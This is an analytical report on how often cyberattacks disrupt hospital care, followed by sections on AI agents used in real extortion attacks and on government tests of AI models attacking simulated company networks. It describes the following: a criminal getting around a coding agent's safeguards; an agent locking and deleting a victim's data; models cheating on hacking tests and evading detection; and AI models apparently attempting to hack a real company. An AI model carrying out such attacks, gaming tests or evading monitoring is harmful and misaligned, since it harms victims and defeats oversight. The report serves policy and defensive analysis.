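### How often attacks disrupt care

The Health Management Academy, a membership organisation for executives of US health systems, has tried to count only the cyberattacks that affect treatment. It reviewed news coverage and hospitals' own statements from January 2022 to September 2026 and found 65, a little over one a month (Van Alstin, *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*). Staff had to work on paper in 58 of them. Hospitals postponed operations, treatments or appointments in 28 and diverted ambulances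 in 26. Twenty-one of the attacks hit two or more hospitals at once. The largest, in May 2024, cut off electronic records at about 140 hospitals.

The table shows this count alongside the number of people whose health data leaked, the figure news reports usually quote. The leak figures come from AHA for 2023, an AHA statement to the Senate for 2024, and Chief Healthcare Executive (2025) for 2025.

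| Year | Attacks that disrupted care | Average per month | People whose health data leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | 0.9 | – |
| 2023 | 21 | 1.8 | 138 million |
| 2024 | 13 | 1.1 | 259 million |
| 2025 | 12 | 1.0 | 42.5 million |
| 2026 (to September) | 8 | 0.9 | – |

The two measures are largely unrelated. The number of people affected fell by more than 80 per cent from 2024 to 2025, mainly because the 2024 figure included the enormous breach at Change Healthcare. The number of disruptive attacks hardly changed over the same period.

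Disruptive attacks were about as common in 2026 as in 2022, with a peak in 2023. This is surprising, because criminals claimed about 50 per cent more victims across all industries in 2025. The numbers are small enough for chance to matter. But if the true rate had doubled from 12 a year to 24, there would have been about 18 attacks in the first nine months of 2026, and the chance of seeing eight or fewer would be below 1 per cent. If the rate had risen by half, the chance would be about 8 per cent. So AI had probably not doubled the frequency of disruptive attacks on US hospitals by September 2026, although a smaller increase could have gone unnoticed.

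This assumes that HMA finds the same share of attacks every year, and it may miss more of the recent ones. Monadnock took eight days to tell the public about a cyber incident. In September 2026 a ransomware group claimed an attack on a Missouri hospital that had lost access to records, but the hospital confirmed neither ransomware nor data theft, according to DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026). Other cases are hard to classify even when the facts are public. Parkview Health disabled its own network in October after noticing suspicious activity, according to DysruptionHub's *Suspected cyber incident blocks Parkview Health patient portal in Indiana and Ohio* (2026). Patients could not use its online portal, but whether that counts as disrupted care is debatable.

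HMA's count also ends before the autumn outages. The University of New Mexico diverted ambulances in October. In November, around the time Monadnock's systems failed, Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California took its systems offline and its pharmacy reported delays with prescriptions (Topping, 2026, *Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California takes systems offline after cyber incident*). Including Monadnock, there were three outages in two months, and HMA's average would predict two, so the autumn does not yet look like a surge.

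### Why the counts differ

Counts of attacks on US health care in 2025 range from a dozen to many thousands. One of the most quoted sources is a yearly survey by the security company Proofpoint and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The HIPAA Journal reports that 93 per cent of the health care organisations surveyed for the 2025 edition had suffered a cyberattack, and that those had suffered 43 on average.

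| Source | What it counts | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HMA | Attacks on hospitals and health systems with publicly reported effects on care | 12 |
| FBI | Ransomware attacks on health care | 460 |
| Federal breach register, as counted by HMA | Breaches of patient data | 776 |
| Proofpoint and Ponemon | Cyberattacks of any kind | 43 per attacked organisation |

Most of the differences come from definitions. The FBI's figure covers clinics, laboratories and other providers as well as hospitals, and it includes attacks that patients never noticed. The survey must include many minor events, since no hospital could keep operating through 43 outages a year.

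The federal register misses some serious attacks because organisations don't have to report attacks that compromise no patient data. HMA found that as many as one in five attacks on hospitals and other providers do not appear there, even after allowing a year for investigation. The share of THREAT's attacks missing from the register was close to that. Some of HMA's 65 disruptive attacks are missing too. The government has no way to track which attacks disrupt care, because no rule requires hospitals to report disruptions.

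Late reports can even reverse a trend. HMA counts 776 breaches for 2025 and reports a third yearly increase in a row. AJMC (2026) reported in May that breaches had fallen from 2024 to 2025. It put the average from September 2025 to January 2026 at 47 a month, below the 65 a month that HMA's total implies for 2025. Organisations often need months to establish what an attacker took, so AJMC probably used figures from before many of the reports had come in.

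HMA is incomplete too, because it leaves out attacks on suppliers. Its count excludes the attack on Change Healthcare and would exclude one like the attack on Synnovis. The count is therefore a fair guide to how often hospitals lose the use of their own computers, but supplier attacks have done some of the most widespread harm.

Surveys of staff give much higher figures for disrupted care. In the 2024 Proofpoint and Ponemon survey, 69 per cent of 648 computer and security specialists said an attack had disrupted care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Disruptive cyberattacks against healthcare on the rise*. The same share of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States would be about 4,000 hospitals in one year. HMA found 13 attacks in 2024, which could have reached only a small fraction of that number, even including the 140-hospital attack. HMA surely misses many short disruptions that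 never make the news, but the gap is so wide that the specialists were probably also counting very small ones.

In the same survey, 28 per cent cited higher mortality. Computer specialists are poorly placed to judge this, since a single hospital would rarely have enough extra deaths for them to notice. Yet these impressions reach policymakers as findings. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, said in a public comment on health care security that nearly a quarter of organisations hit by ransomware "saw increased patient mortality". *Healthcare Cyberattacks Increasing and Having a Greater Impact on Patient Care* (Alder, 2026) reports that the 2026 Proofpoint and Ponemon survey again found that attacks were increasing and doing more harm to care. HMA's count does not support the claim that attacks are increasing, at least for those serious enough to become public.

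### Recovery and preparation

How long hospitals take to recover matters as much as how often they go down, and recent recoveries have been slow. Ten facilities of AnMed, a health system in South Carolina, were still closed a week after an attack in the summer of 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack*). An expert quoted in the article called prolonged recovery a problem across the industry. After the attack on Change Healthcare, 60 per cent of the hospitals AHA surveyed estimated their return to normal at between two weeks and three months, even though the failed computers belonged to another company.

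Recovery is slow partly because a hospital has to check each system for malicious software before switching it back on, as the hospital in Guadeloupe is doing. Otherwise, the attackers may still be inside when the records come back. Staff then have to enter weeks of paper notes into the computer. Backups give the hospital something to restore, but they do not remove this work. Ireland's health service had the key to its locked files within a week but still needed months to recover.

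According to the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), better protection on individual computers and more reliable backups kept off the network have prompted a rise in attacks on health care organisations that only steal data. The reasoning is sound, because a hospital that can restore its own records has less need to buy a decryption key. It would also help explain why breaches have increased while HMA's count of disruptive attacks has not. But criminals might have moved towards data theft anyway, because it takes less work.

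Most data on hospitals' preparedness come from companies that sell them security. Fortified Health Security assessed its North American clients between 2023 and June 2025 against the Cybersecurity Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST. HMP Global Learning Network's *Cybersecurity Failures Disrupt Patient Care in 70% of Health Care Organizations* reports that one of the most persistent weaknesses was lacking a single strategy for managing risk across the organisation, although clients had made progress in some other areas. Fortified's clients are not a random sample, and they may be better prepared than most because they pay for help or less prepared because they needed it.

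The 70 per cent in that headline is also imprecise. Dissent (2025), in *70% of healthcare cyberattacks result in delayed patient care, report finds*, quotes a more exact version, in which 70 per cent of the organisations that reported an incident said it had affected care in some form. This figure leaves out organisations that reported no incident. It also differs from the share of attacks that affected care, since one organisation may have suffered many attacks of which only one did so.

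None of these figures measures how many hospitals have tested restoring a whole system from backup, or have practised working on paper for longer than a shift. Those two numbers would be more useful than most of the published ones, because both kinds of preparation directly affect how long an outage lasts and how dangerous it is for patients. In KFF Health News' *When Hospital Cyberattacks Compromise Care, Not Just Data*, cybersecurity experts said that many hospitals are unprepared for long outages. That fits what happened in Ireland, where many staff had never kept records on paper. A drill of a few hours can teach nurses where the forms are, but it can't show a hospital what happens in the third week, when the paper has piled up and staff are exhausted.

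### Rural hospitals

Small rural hospitals stand to lose the most from a ransomware attack and have the least money to prepare for one. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) used the THREAT database and Medicare claims from 2016 to 2021 to compare attacked rural and urban hospitals with hospitals that had not been attacked.

| Change in the first week of an attack | Rural hospitals | Urban hospitals |
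|---|---|---|
| Inpatient admissions | −14.7% | −16.9% |
| Outpatient visits | −35.3% | −22.0% |
| Emergency room visits | −10.0% | −19.3% |

All six falls are statistically significant, and inpatient admissions returned to normal within two to three weeks. The study treats the effects as comparable in size. Emergency visits fell only half as much at rural hospitals, perhaps because people there had nowhere else to go. But the reported P values suggest that a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

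The distances differ far more, with the nearest unaffected hospital four to seven times further from rural hospitals than from urban ones. If an ambulance takes 8 minutes to get there in a city, a rural trip five times as long takes 40 minutes, and the patient reaches a doctor about half an hour later. An attack that lowers patient numbers equally in both places could therefore do much more harm in rural areas. The study measured patient numbers and revenue, not deaths, so nobody yet knows how much more.

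The same distance makes diversion a worse choice for a rural hospital. A city hospital with no working scanner can send a stroke patient to a nearby hospital with little delay. For a rural hospital, it may be safer to treat some patients using paper records than to send them away. Practice in working on paper is therefore more valuable to rural hospitals, which can least afford it.

### The argument over required standards

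The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already requires US hospitals to have plans for backing up data, recovering it and continuing to work in an emergency. But a hospital may replace testing of those plans with another measure, or skip it entirely, if it documents why testing would not be reasonable.

In January 2025 the US health department, HHS, proposed to remove most of this flexibility. Hospitals would have to test their plans every year and have written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours. Monadnock was still without most of its systems after more than three weeks. A written procedure does not guarantee a fast recovery, but a hospital that had to test one would learn before an attack if it could not recover within 72 hours.

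HHS planned to publish a final rule in May 2026, and the proposal would give organisations 240 days after publication to comply. Even on that timetable, hospitals would have had until around the end of the year, so the old rule still applied during the outages of 2026. *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis* (Geller, 2026) reported in August 2026 that experts were still naming regulatory failures, tight funding and the merging of health systems as causes of serious hacking risk.

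One good argument for compulsory standards is that some of the harm from a hospital's outage falls on others. Cheshire Medical Center and UC San Diego had to take in patients because of security failures at hospitals they did not run. A hospital that considers only its own losses will spend too little on prevention.

Hospitals' main objection to the rule is its cost, which HHS estimated at about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, spread over all the organisations the law covers. US agencies usually value preventing one death at around $13 million, so the rule would have to prevent about 460 deaths a year to justify $6 billion by preventing deaths alone. The Medicare study's estimate comes to about 12 deaths a year. The true toll is higher because the study covers only some patients, but it would have to be nearly forty times as high to reach 460. On present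 numbers, the economic case therefore depends mainly on avoiding breaches, lost revenue and cancelled treatment. It would become much stronger if AI made attacks several times more frequent or more severe.

AHA also argues that hospitals are the wrong target for the proposed rule. It says that over 80 per cent of the stolen health records came from suppliers, insurers and other organisations outside hospitals. That is a strong point about privacy, but it says little about patient safety, because patients on a ward depend on their hospital's computers however few records it loses. The rule would also apply to many suppliers.

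The objection is strongest for small rural hospitals. If the cost of compliance forced one to close, its patients would face the longer drive permanently instead of for a few weeks. Public money could resolve much of this conflict. After the attack in Guadeloupe, France's health minister said the government planned to secure long-term funding for hospital cybersecurity through the 2027 social security budget.

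## AI in real extortion attacks, 2025 to 2026

Public reports from August 2025 to November 2026 describe in some detail three cases in which criminals used AI agents in extortion attacks. The victims in the earliest case included health care providers, from which the attacker stole patient data. But as of early December 2026, no public report documents the use of AI in an attack that shut down a hospital's computers.

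### Data theft from at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, against potentially 17 or more organisations within a month. The targets included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies, religious institutions and a defence contractor.

The agent worked at every stage of the crime. It searched for vulnerable organisations, helped break into their networks, wrote and disguised malicious software, and copied data. It sorted the stolen records, used the victims' finances to estimate how much each could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, with deadlines of two or three days. The criminal set the goal, gave the agent written guidance and got around its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the agent still made important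 decisions itself, such as which data to take and how to word the threats.

The attacker locked no systems, so this was data extortion, and a hospital among the victims could have kept treating patients as usual. Anthropic's report includes a simulated example of the agent's summary after a break-in, which lists destroying backups and locking the whole network among the attacker's options. If that reflects what the attacker could do, some victims avoided an outage only because the attacker chose to steal data instead.

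An AI company gets an unusually good view of this kind of crime because it can examine how the criminal used its model, but it sees much less of what happens to the victims. Anthropic's account names no victims and reports no payments, and the word "potentially" leaves unclear how many of the 17 organisations were seriously harmed. The company also can't see what a criminal does by hand or with another company's model.

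Outsiders can't easily check such an account. Anthropic later reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude in a separate campaign that involved little human help. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that experts thought the company had probably exaggerated the AI's independence, though TechRadar accepted that AI had done roughly 80–90 per cent of the work.

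Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. Victim counts give this some support. Check Point counted 117 ransomware groups in the third quarter of 2026, and they named an average of about eight victims each per month, half as many as this one operator may have attacked. The comparison is rough because groups often don't name victims who pay, and many of the groups are tiny. Clop's 2021 campaign hit more than 100 organisations, so data theft on this scale was also possible before AI agents.

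Nobody knows how many organisations the same criminal could have attacked without AI, so we can't determine the size of the uplift from this case. It was most likely volume uplift, since the agent saved the criminal a great deal of time on each victim.

### JADEPUFFER

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent. Sysdig named the attacker JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent got into one server, searched it for passwords and other secrets, and used it to attack a second server that held the victim's databases. There the agent locked 1,342 configuration settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted entire databases.

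The victim does not appear to have been a hospital. Sysdig has not named it, but The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) calls it a company. The names of the deleted databases refer to customers, invitations and points, which would be unusual for a hospital.

#### Why analysts concluded that an AI was acting

Sysdig recorded more than 600 commands. Many contained notes in plain English explaining the purpose of each step, which AI models tend to add and human hackers rarely write. These notes are weak evidence that an AI agent ran the commands, because a person could have asked a chatbot for the code and run it by hand.

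The speed of the corrections is better evidence that the attacker used AI. When one login failed, the attacker found the cause and issued a working 15-line correction 31 seconds later. A person is unlikely to have done this so quickly, and an ordinary script could have done it only if its author had foreseen the error. Clark describes several such corrections, each suited to the failure it fixed.

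The attacker also read ordinary text that someone had planted on the system, and its response made sense only if it had understood that text. The planted text suggests that the first server may have been a decoy for studying attackers, which would explain how Sysdig could see so much.

Clark's last piece of evidence, the payment address in the ransom note, is ambiguous. The address is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin, and the criminal could have supplied it. Sysdig can't tell which happened because it could not see the instructions he gave the agent.

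#### What a person still did

Clark told reporters that a person was still heavily involved in the attack, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. This person chose the victim, set up the servers behind the attack and started the agent. Some accounts went further than the evidence. OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes the agent as locking and deleting data "without human intervention".

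The criminal probably also supplied the login details for the database server. The agent used an administrator's account there, but Sysdig never saw it find the password, so he may have had it from an earlier break-in. If so, AI replaced most of the work an affiliate does after getting in, but a person still supplied the access to the database server. Affiliates now buy this kind of access from brokers, and its supply probably limits the number of attacks.

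Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, objected that many reports had overlooked the operator. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes him as saying the operator looked like an amateur for not making sure the agent kept the key and not providing his own payment address. Walton treats it as settled that the operator did not provide the address, but Clark leaves this open.

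The whole case also depends on research by one company, Sysdig. Brandefense (2026), another security company, notes that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed it. However, Sysdig published enough detail for other specialists to assess its reasoning, and Walton accepts that an AI model carried out the attack. The doubts are mainly about how much the operator had planned in advance.

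### Data that no ransom could recover

In an ordinary ransomware attack, the criminals keep the key that unlocks the data so they can sell it to the victim. JADEPUFFER's agent generated a random key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the locked settings even by paying. Even a working key would not have restored the deleted databases. The agent wrote in its code that it had copied them elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

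The same mistake could make an attack on a hospital much more severe. Ireland's health service took months to recover from its 2021 attack even with the decryption key. After an attack like JADEPUFFER's, a hospital would have no key and would depend entirely on its backups.

If a hospital's latest usable backup is two weeks old, it can restore most patients' histories but loses every test result, prescription and treatment note from those two weeks. A woman halfway through radiotherapy may have received eight doses in that time, and her doctors must work out from paper notes and her memory how many she still needs. If the attacker has also destroyed the backups, the hospital may lose her earlier scans too, and no later scan can show how big her tumour was before treatment.

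The missing decryption key would probably make less difference in the first few days, when staff would be working on paper anyway. The extra harm would come later, from longer downtime and permanently lost records.

Criminals who want to be paid have good reason to avoid this mistake, since victims will stop paying if payment achieves nothing. But a beginner may not know what to check, and AI could allow more beginners to carry out attacks. A beginner might succeed less often than an experienced affiliate but do more lasting damage when he does. JADEPUFFER's operator seems to have learned quickly. Later in July, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reported that he had returned with purpose-built ransomware aimed at trained AI models, this time with a key he could recover.

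### An attack on British schools

The case most like a hospital attack took place in September 2026, when criminals used the 3AM group's ransomware against schools in the UK. *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that they locked 37 computers and broke into three networks. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) reports that they also stole financial data.

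The security company Bitdefender investigated what Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, calls the first hybrid attack it has examined, in which a person seems to have done some of the work and an AI agent the rest. The person apparently chose the objectives, while the agent carried out repetitive steps, interpreted the results and retried what had failed, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*.

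The evidence for AI is again indirect. Some commands contained errors typical of a model generating commands without access to the documentation, and Ofonagoro calls the AI use only "possible". Unlike Anthropic, Bitdefender could not directly observe any use of a model.

| | Anthropic's case, 2025 | JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | 3AM, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the evidence | The model's developer | A security company that recorded the commands | A security company that investigated the attack |
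| What a person did | Set the goal and gave the agent guidance | Chose the victim, set up servers, probably supplied a login | Chose the objectives |
| What AI did | Work at every stage, from finding victims to writing ransom notes | Searching, moving between servers, locking and deleting data, writing the ransom note | Probably repetitive steps and retries |
| Result | Data theft, potentially from 17 or more organisations | One victim's data locked or deleted, with no way to unlock it | 37 computers locked, financial data stolen |

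The school attack matters for hospitals because it combined an AI agent with an existing group's ransomware and disabled computers at a public service. JADEPUFFER had no known connection to an existing ransomware group. If agents can do the repetitive part of locking a network, groups will have less reason to settle for data theft.

But the attack was small. A hospital has far more than 37 computers, and ransomware groups have locked much larger networks without AI. The agent may have saved the criminals some time without changing the result.

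### The false alarm of 2025

In 2025, security researchers found a ransomware prototype from New York University and mistook it for a criminal tool, Tom's Hardware reported. The prototype, which had no victims, used an AI model to select files, copy some and lock the rest.

To establish that a crime took place, investigators need evidence that someone used malicious code against a real target, not only that the code works. Such evidence exists for Anthropic's case, JADEPUFFER and the school attack, although Sysdig's account is the only evidence for JADEPUFFER.

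One complete run of the prototype used about 23,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, and cost about $0.70. The NYU team noted that open-weight models would avoid that charge. A real attack on an unfamiliar network would need far more attempts, but even a thousand times the cost would be only about $700. GuidePoint's severe cases imply an expected income of about $53,000 per victim for an affiliate, so the price of AI is unlikely to deter many criminals.

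### No documented hospital outage

Anthropic's case, in which health care providers had data stolen, is still the clearest evidence of AI use against the sector, even after the November 2026 outages in New Hampshire and Guadeloupe. Antoniuk reports that French prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation into the Guadeloupe attack. The investigation may eventually establish how the attackers worked.

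Criminals may already have used AI against hospitals without anyone noticing. The evidence in the three published cases came from a developer that could examine how its own model was used and from specialists who could study the attacker's commands in detail. For a hospital recovering from an attack, reopening operating theatres is more urgent than finding out whether a person or an AI agent issued a command. If investigators do find out, the hospital may have legal reasons to say little about it.

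The Health Management Academy's count of disruptive attacks on US hospitals shows no surge up to September 2026. This is limited evidence, but if AI already plays a part in many of these attacks, it has probably replaced work that criminals used to do themselves more than it has added new attacks.

### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys suggest that AI use is far more common than the documented cases. The security company Semperis asked 1,200 computer and security specialists in nine countries about ransomware, and 84 per cent of the victims among them reported that attackers had used AI, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. That figure is a share of victims, not of attacks as the headline says. Many of these victims probably couldn't know whether attackers had used AI. Bitdefender examined the school attack closely and still had to infer from the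 agent's mistakes that one was involved, whereas a survey respondent might report AI use because an email looked unusually well written. Criminals probably use AI widely for small tasks, but the survey doesn't measure how often an agent carries out an attack.

AHA mainly describes AI-run attacks as something that "may" happen, and the example it cites is an attack that Anthropic documented in 2025. Clark argues that anyone who can pay for an agent can now run ransomware, and so expects more and broader attacks. As of early July, however, Sysdig had not seen JADEPUFFER attack anyone else, CyberScoop reported.

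ZeroFox, which also sells security services, thinks a lack of expertise has "very likely" been the main limit on ransomware for years. If that is right, AI agents could make attacks much more frequent. But affiliates also need access to victims, and those victims must be willing to pay. JADEPUFFER's operator apparently had a working password before he began, and he left his victim with no reason to pay.

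Roey Eliyahu, head of the security vendor Salt Security, says in IT Pro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* that the time between the first warning and serious damage is now "measured in seconds, not hours". He bases this on agents' ability to correct a failed step in under a minute, as JADEPUFFER's agent did in 31 seconds. But a whole attack takes longer than one correction, and Clark mentions JADEPUFFER sessions that were weeks apart. Active defenders may therefore still have time to stop an agent, but they can no longer count on a failed step to delay it for long.

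## Tests of AI models on simulated company networks

Evaluators can find out how much of an attack an AI model could carry out alone by giving it a target, a budget and no human help. Investigators can rarely tell this after a real attack. Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models before and after release. In April 2026, AISI reported that the best model it had tested sometimes took over a small, weakly defended network. In December, it reported that two newer models had taken over a much better protected network in every completed run.

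### Puzzles and time horizons

In the simplest test, the model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts these puzzles into four levels. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest, at expert level, usually require more than ten years' experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could solve an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a later comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a gap within the margin of error.

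A puzzle tests one skill at a time, while a real attack can take dozens of steps that depend on one another. Puzzles also rarely include the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid, as *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) points out.

Researchers can combine a model's results on many puzzles into a time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a chosen probability. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes of expert working time, with 80 per cent reliability.

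Several groups have estimated how quickly time horizons double. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research that involved ten professional security experts. METR, a non-profit research group, measures time horizons for software engineering, a broader but related skill. The last column of the table is calculated from the doubling times.

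| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, made in February 2026, for progress since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Four doublings would turn 16 minutes into more than four hours. That would take 32 months at AISI's first estimate of the doubling time, but only 19 months at its second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether their results marked the start of a faster trend.

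The estimates for the newest models are the least certain because the tests have too few hard tasks. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI had also timed people on only slightly more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The earlier trend is more certain, since leaving out any one model only moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

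The token budget also affects the results. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens to compare old models with new ones, but acknowledges that this limit understates what the new ones can do. According to The Decoder's *Standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, no tested model could complete AISI's simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. A model may therefore fail a test only because the evaluators stopped it too early.

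Cheating can instead make scores too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. If a model reaches the goal through a shortcut that exists only in the test, its success doesn't show what it would achieve on a hospital's network.

### The Last Ones

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test AI models on a whole attack. It simulates a company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network but no login details, and has to reach a protected database. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

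The 95 per cent intervals in the table show how little ten runs can establish about a model's true success rate.

| Model | Complete attacks | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |

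The intervals overlap too much for the table to rank the models reliably, but it does show that models from several companies could complete such an attack without help, which no model had done before April 2026. Failed runs often completed much of the attack. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

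A success rate of 30 per cent may be enough for a criminal who can try again. If the attempts are independent, five of them give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. But this assumes nobody notices the failures. On a guarded network, every failed attempt gives the defenders another chance to find and shut out the attacker.

Kimi K3 is particularly relevant to crime because its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, later released it as an open-weight model. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports on the joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3's one success came about three months after AISI reported the first success by Mythos Preview.

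The gap was wider on tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models fully succeeded on 20 of 41 such tasks, while Kimi K3 succeeded on none. CAISI calls these results preliminary because they rest on a small set of tests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that earlier open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. They were also cheaper, with a full-length run on a range costing about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. But DeepSeek V4-Pro was also much weaker, and on The Last Ones it did worse than a mid-range Claude model released seven months earlier.

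### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI deliberately left a route for the model to find in an earlier range, The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range has stronger security controls and no planted route.

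AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt, though it might have succeeded with more time or a larger budget. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for its success rate at 74 per cent.

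GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. It needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI took five months to build the range, and some news reports compared that with the five-hour run, but a human attacker might need far less time to break in.

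Both Astra models formed theories about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This makes it less likely that they were only repeating attacks described in their training data.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a detailed list of the test conditions:

- The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to hacking requests in public use.
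- The network had automatic security controls, but no security team watched it or responded.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details.
- The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
- The models had no internet access.

Because of the setup error, the test does not show whether the models could have broken in from outside. The error did not make the range easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and failed every time. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version of the range.

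AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of the models' ability on this network, since more time or better tools could only help them. But they might do worse on a real network, where someone might be watching. AISI's results support OpenAI's decision to place both models in its highest category of cyber risk.

### Irregular's tests on real products

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested GPT-6 Astra on current software and hardware instead of a simulated company. Irregular had not planted any weaknesses in these products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

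| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for an AI model. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, and Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

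This result is compatible with AISI's finding that the same model broke into a hardened network every time, because the two tests required different things. Irregular set the model a specific goal on each product, whereas an attacker on a network can look for the weakest of many systems and ignore the rest. Zero Energy followed many good practices, but parts of it may still have been weaker than Irregular's hardest targets. A hospital that buys a few very secure products therefore gains little if other products on the same network are easy to attack.

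In a second set of tests, Irregular gave the models ten long scenarios in which they had to plan an attack and recover from failures, which is closer to an affiliate's work than solving single puzzles is. The average success rate rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

### Attacks on guarded systems

In short tasks that tested whether a model could avoid detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 51 per cent. GPT-6 Astra was much better at breaking into systems but apparently no better at going unnoticed. If the same is true on real networks, active defenders will remain useful even as models become better at the rest of an attack. However, staying hidden in a hospital for 15 hours may be much harder or much easier than avoiding detection in these short tasks.

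AISI's published range results do not show whether a model could succeed against active defenders. In April 2026, AISI was planning to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but nobody was defending the Zero Energy range when it tested the Astra models. Its ranges have also not penalized actions that would set off an alarm, so a model that takes many such actions can score as well as one that avoids them.

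The closest thing to a test against defenders happened by accident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended them off with considerable effort and help from open-weight models. Other accounts describe the incident as a breach, so it is weak evidence that defenders can keep such models out. It does show that a real security team can respond during an attack by AI agents.

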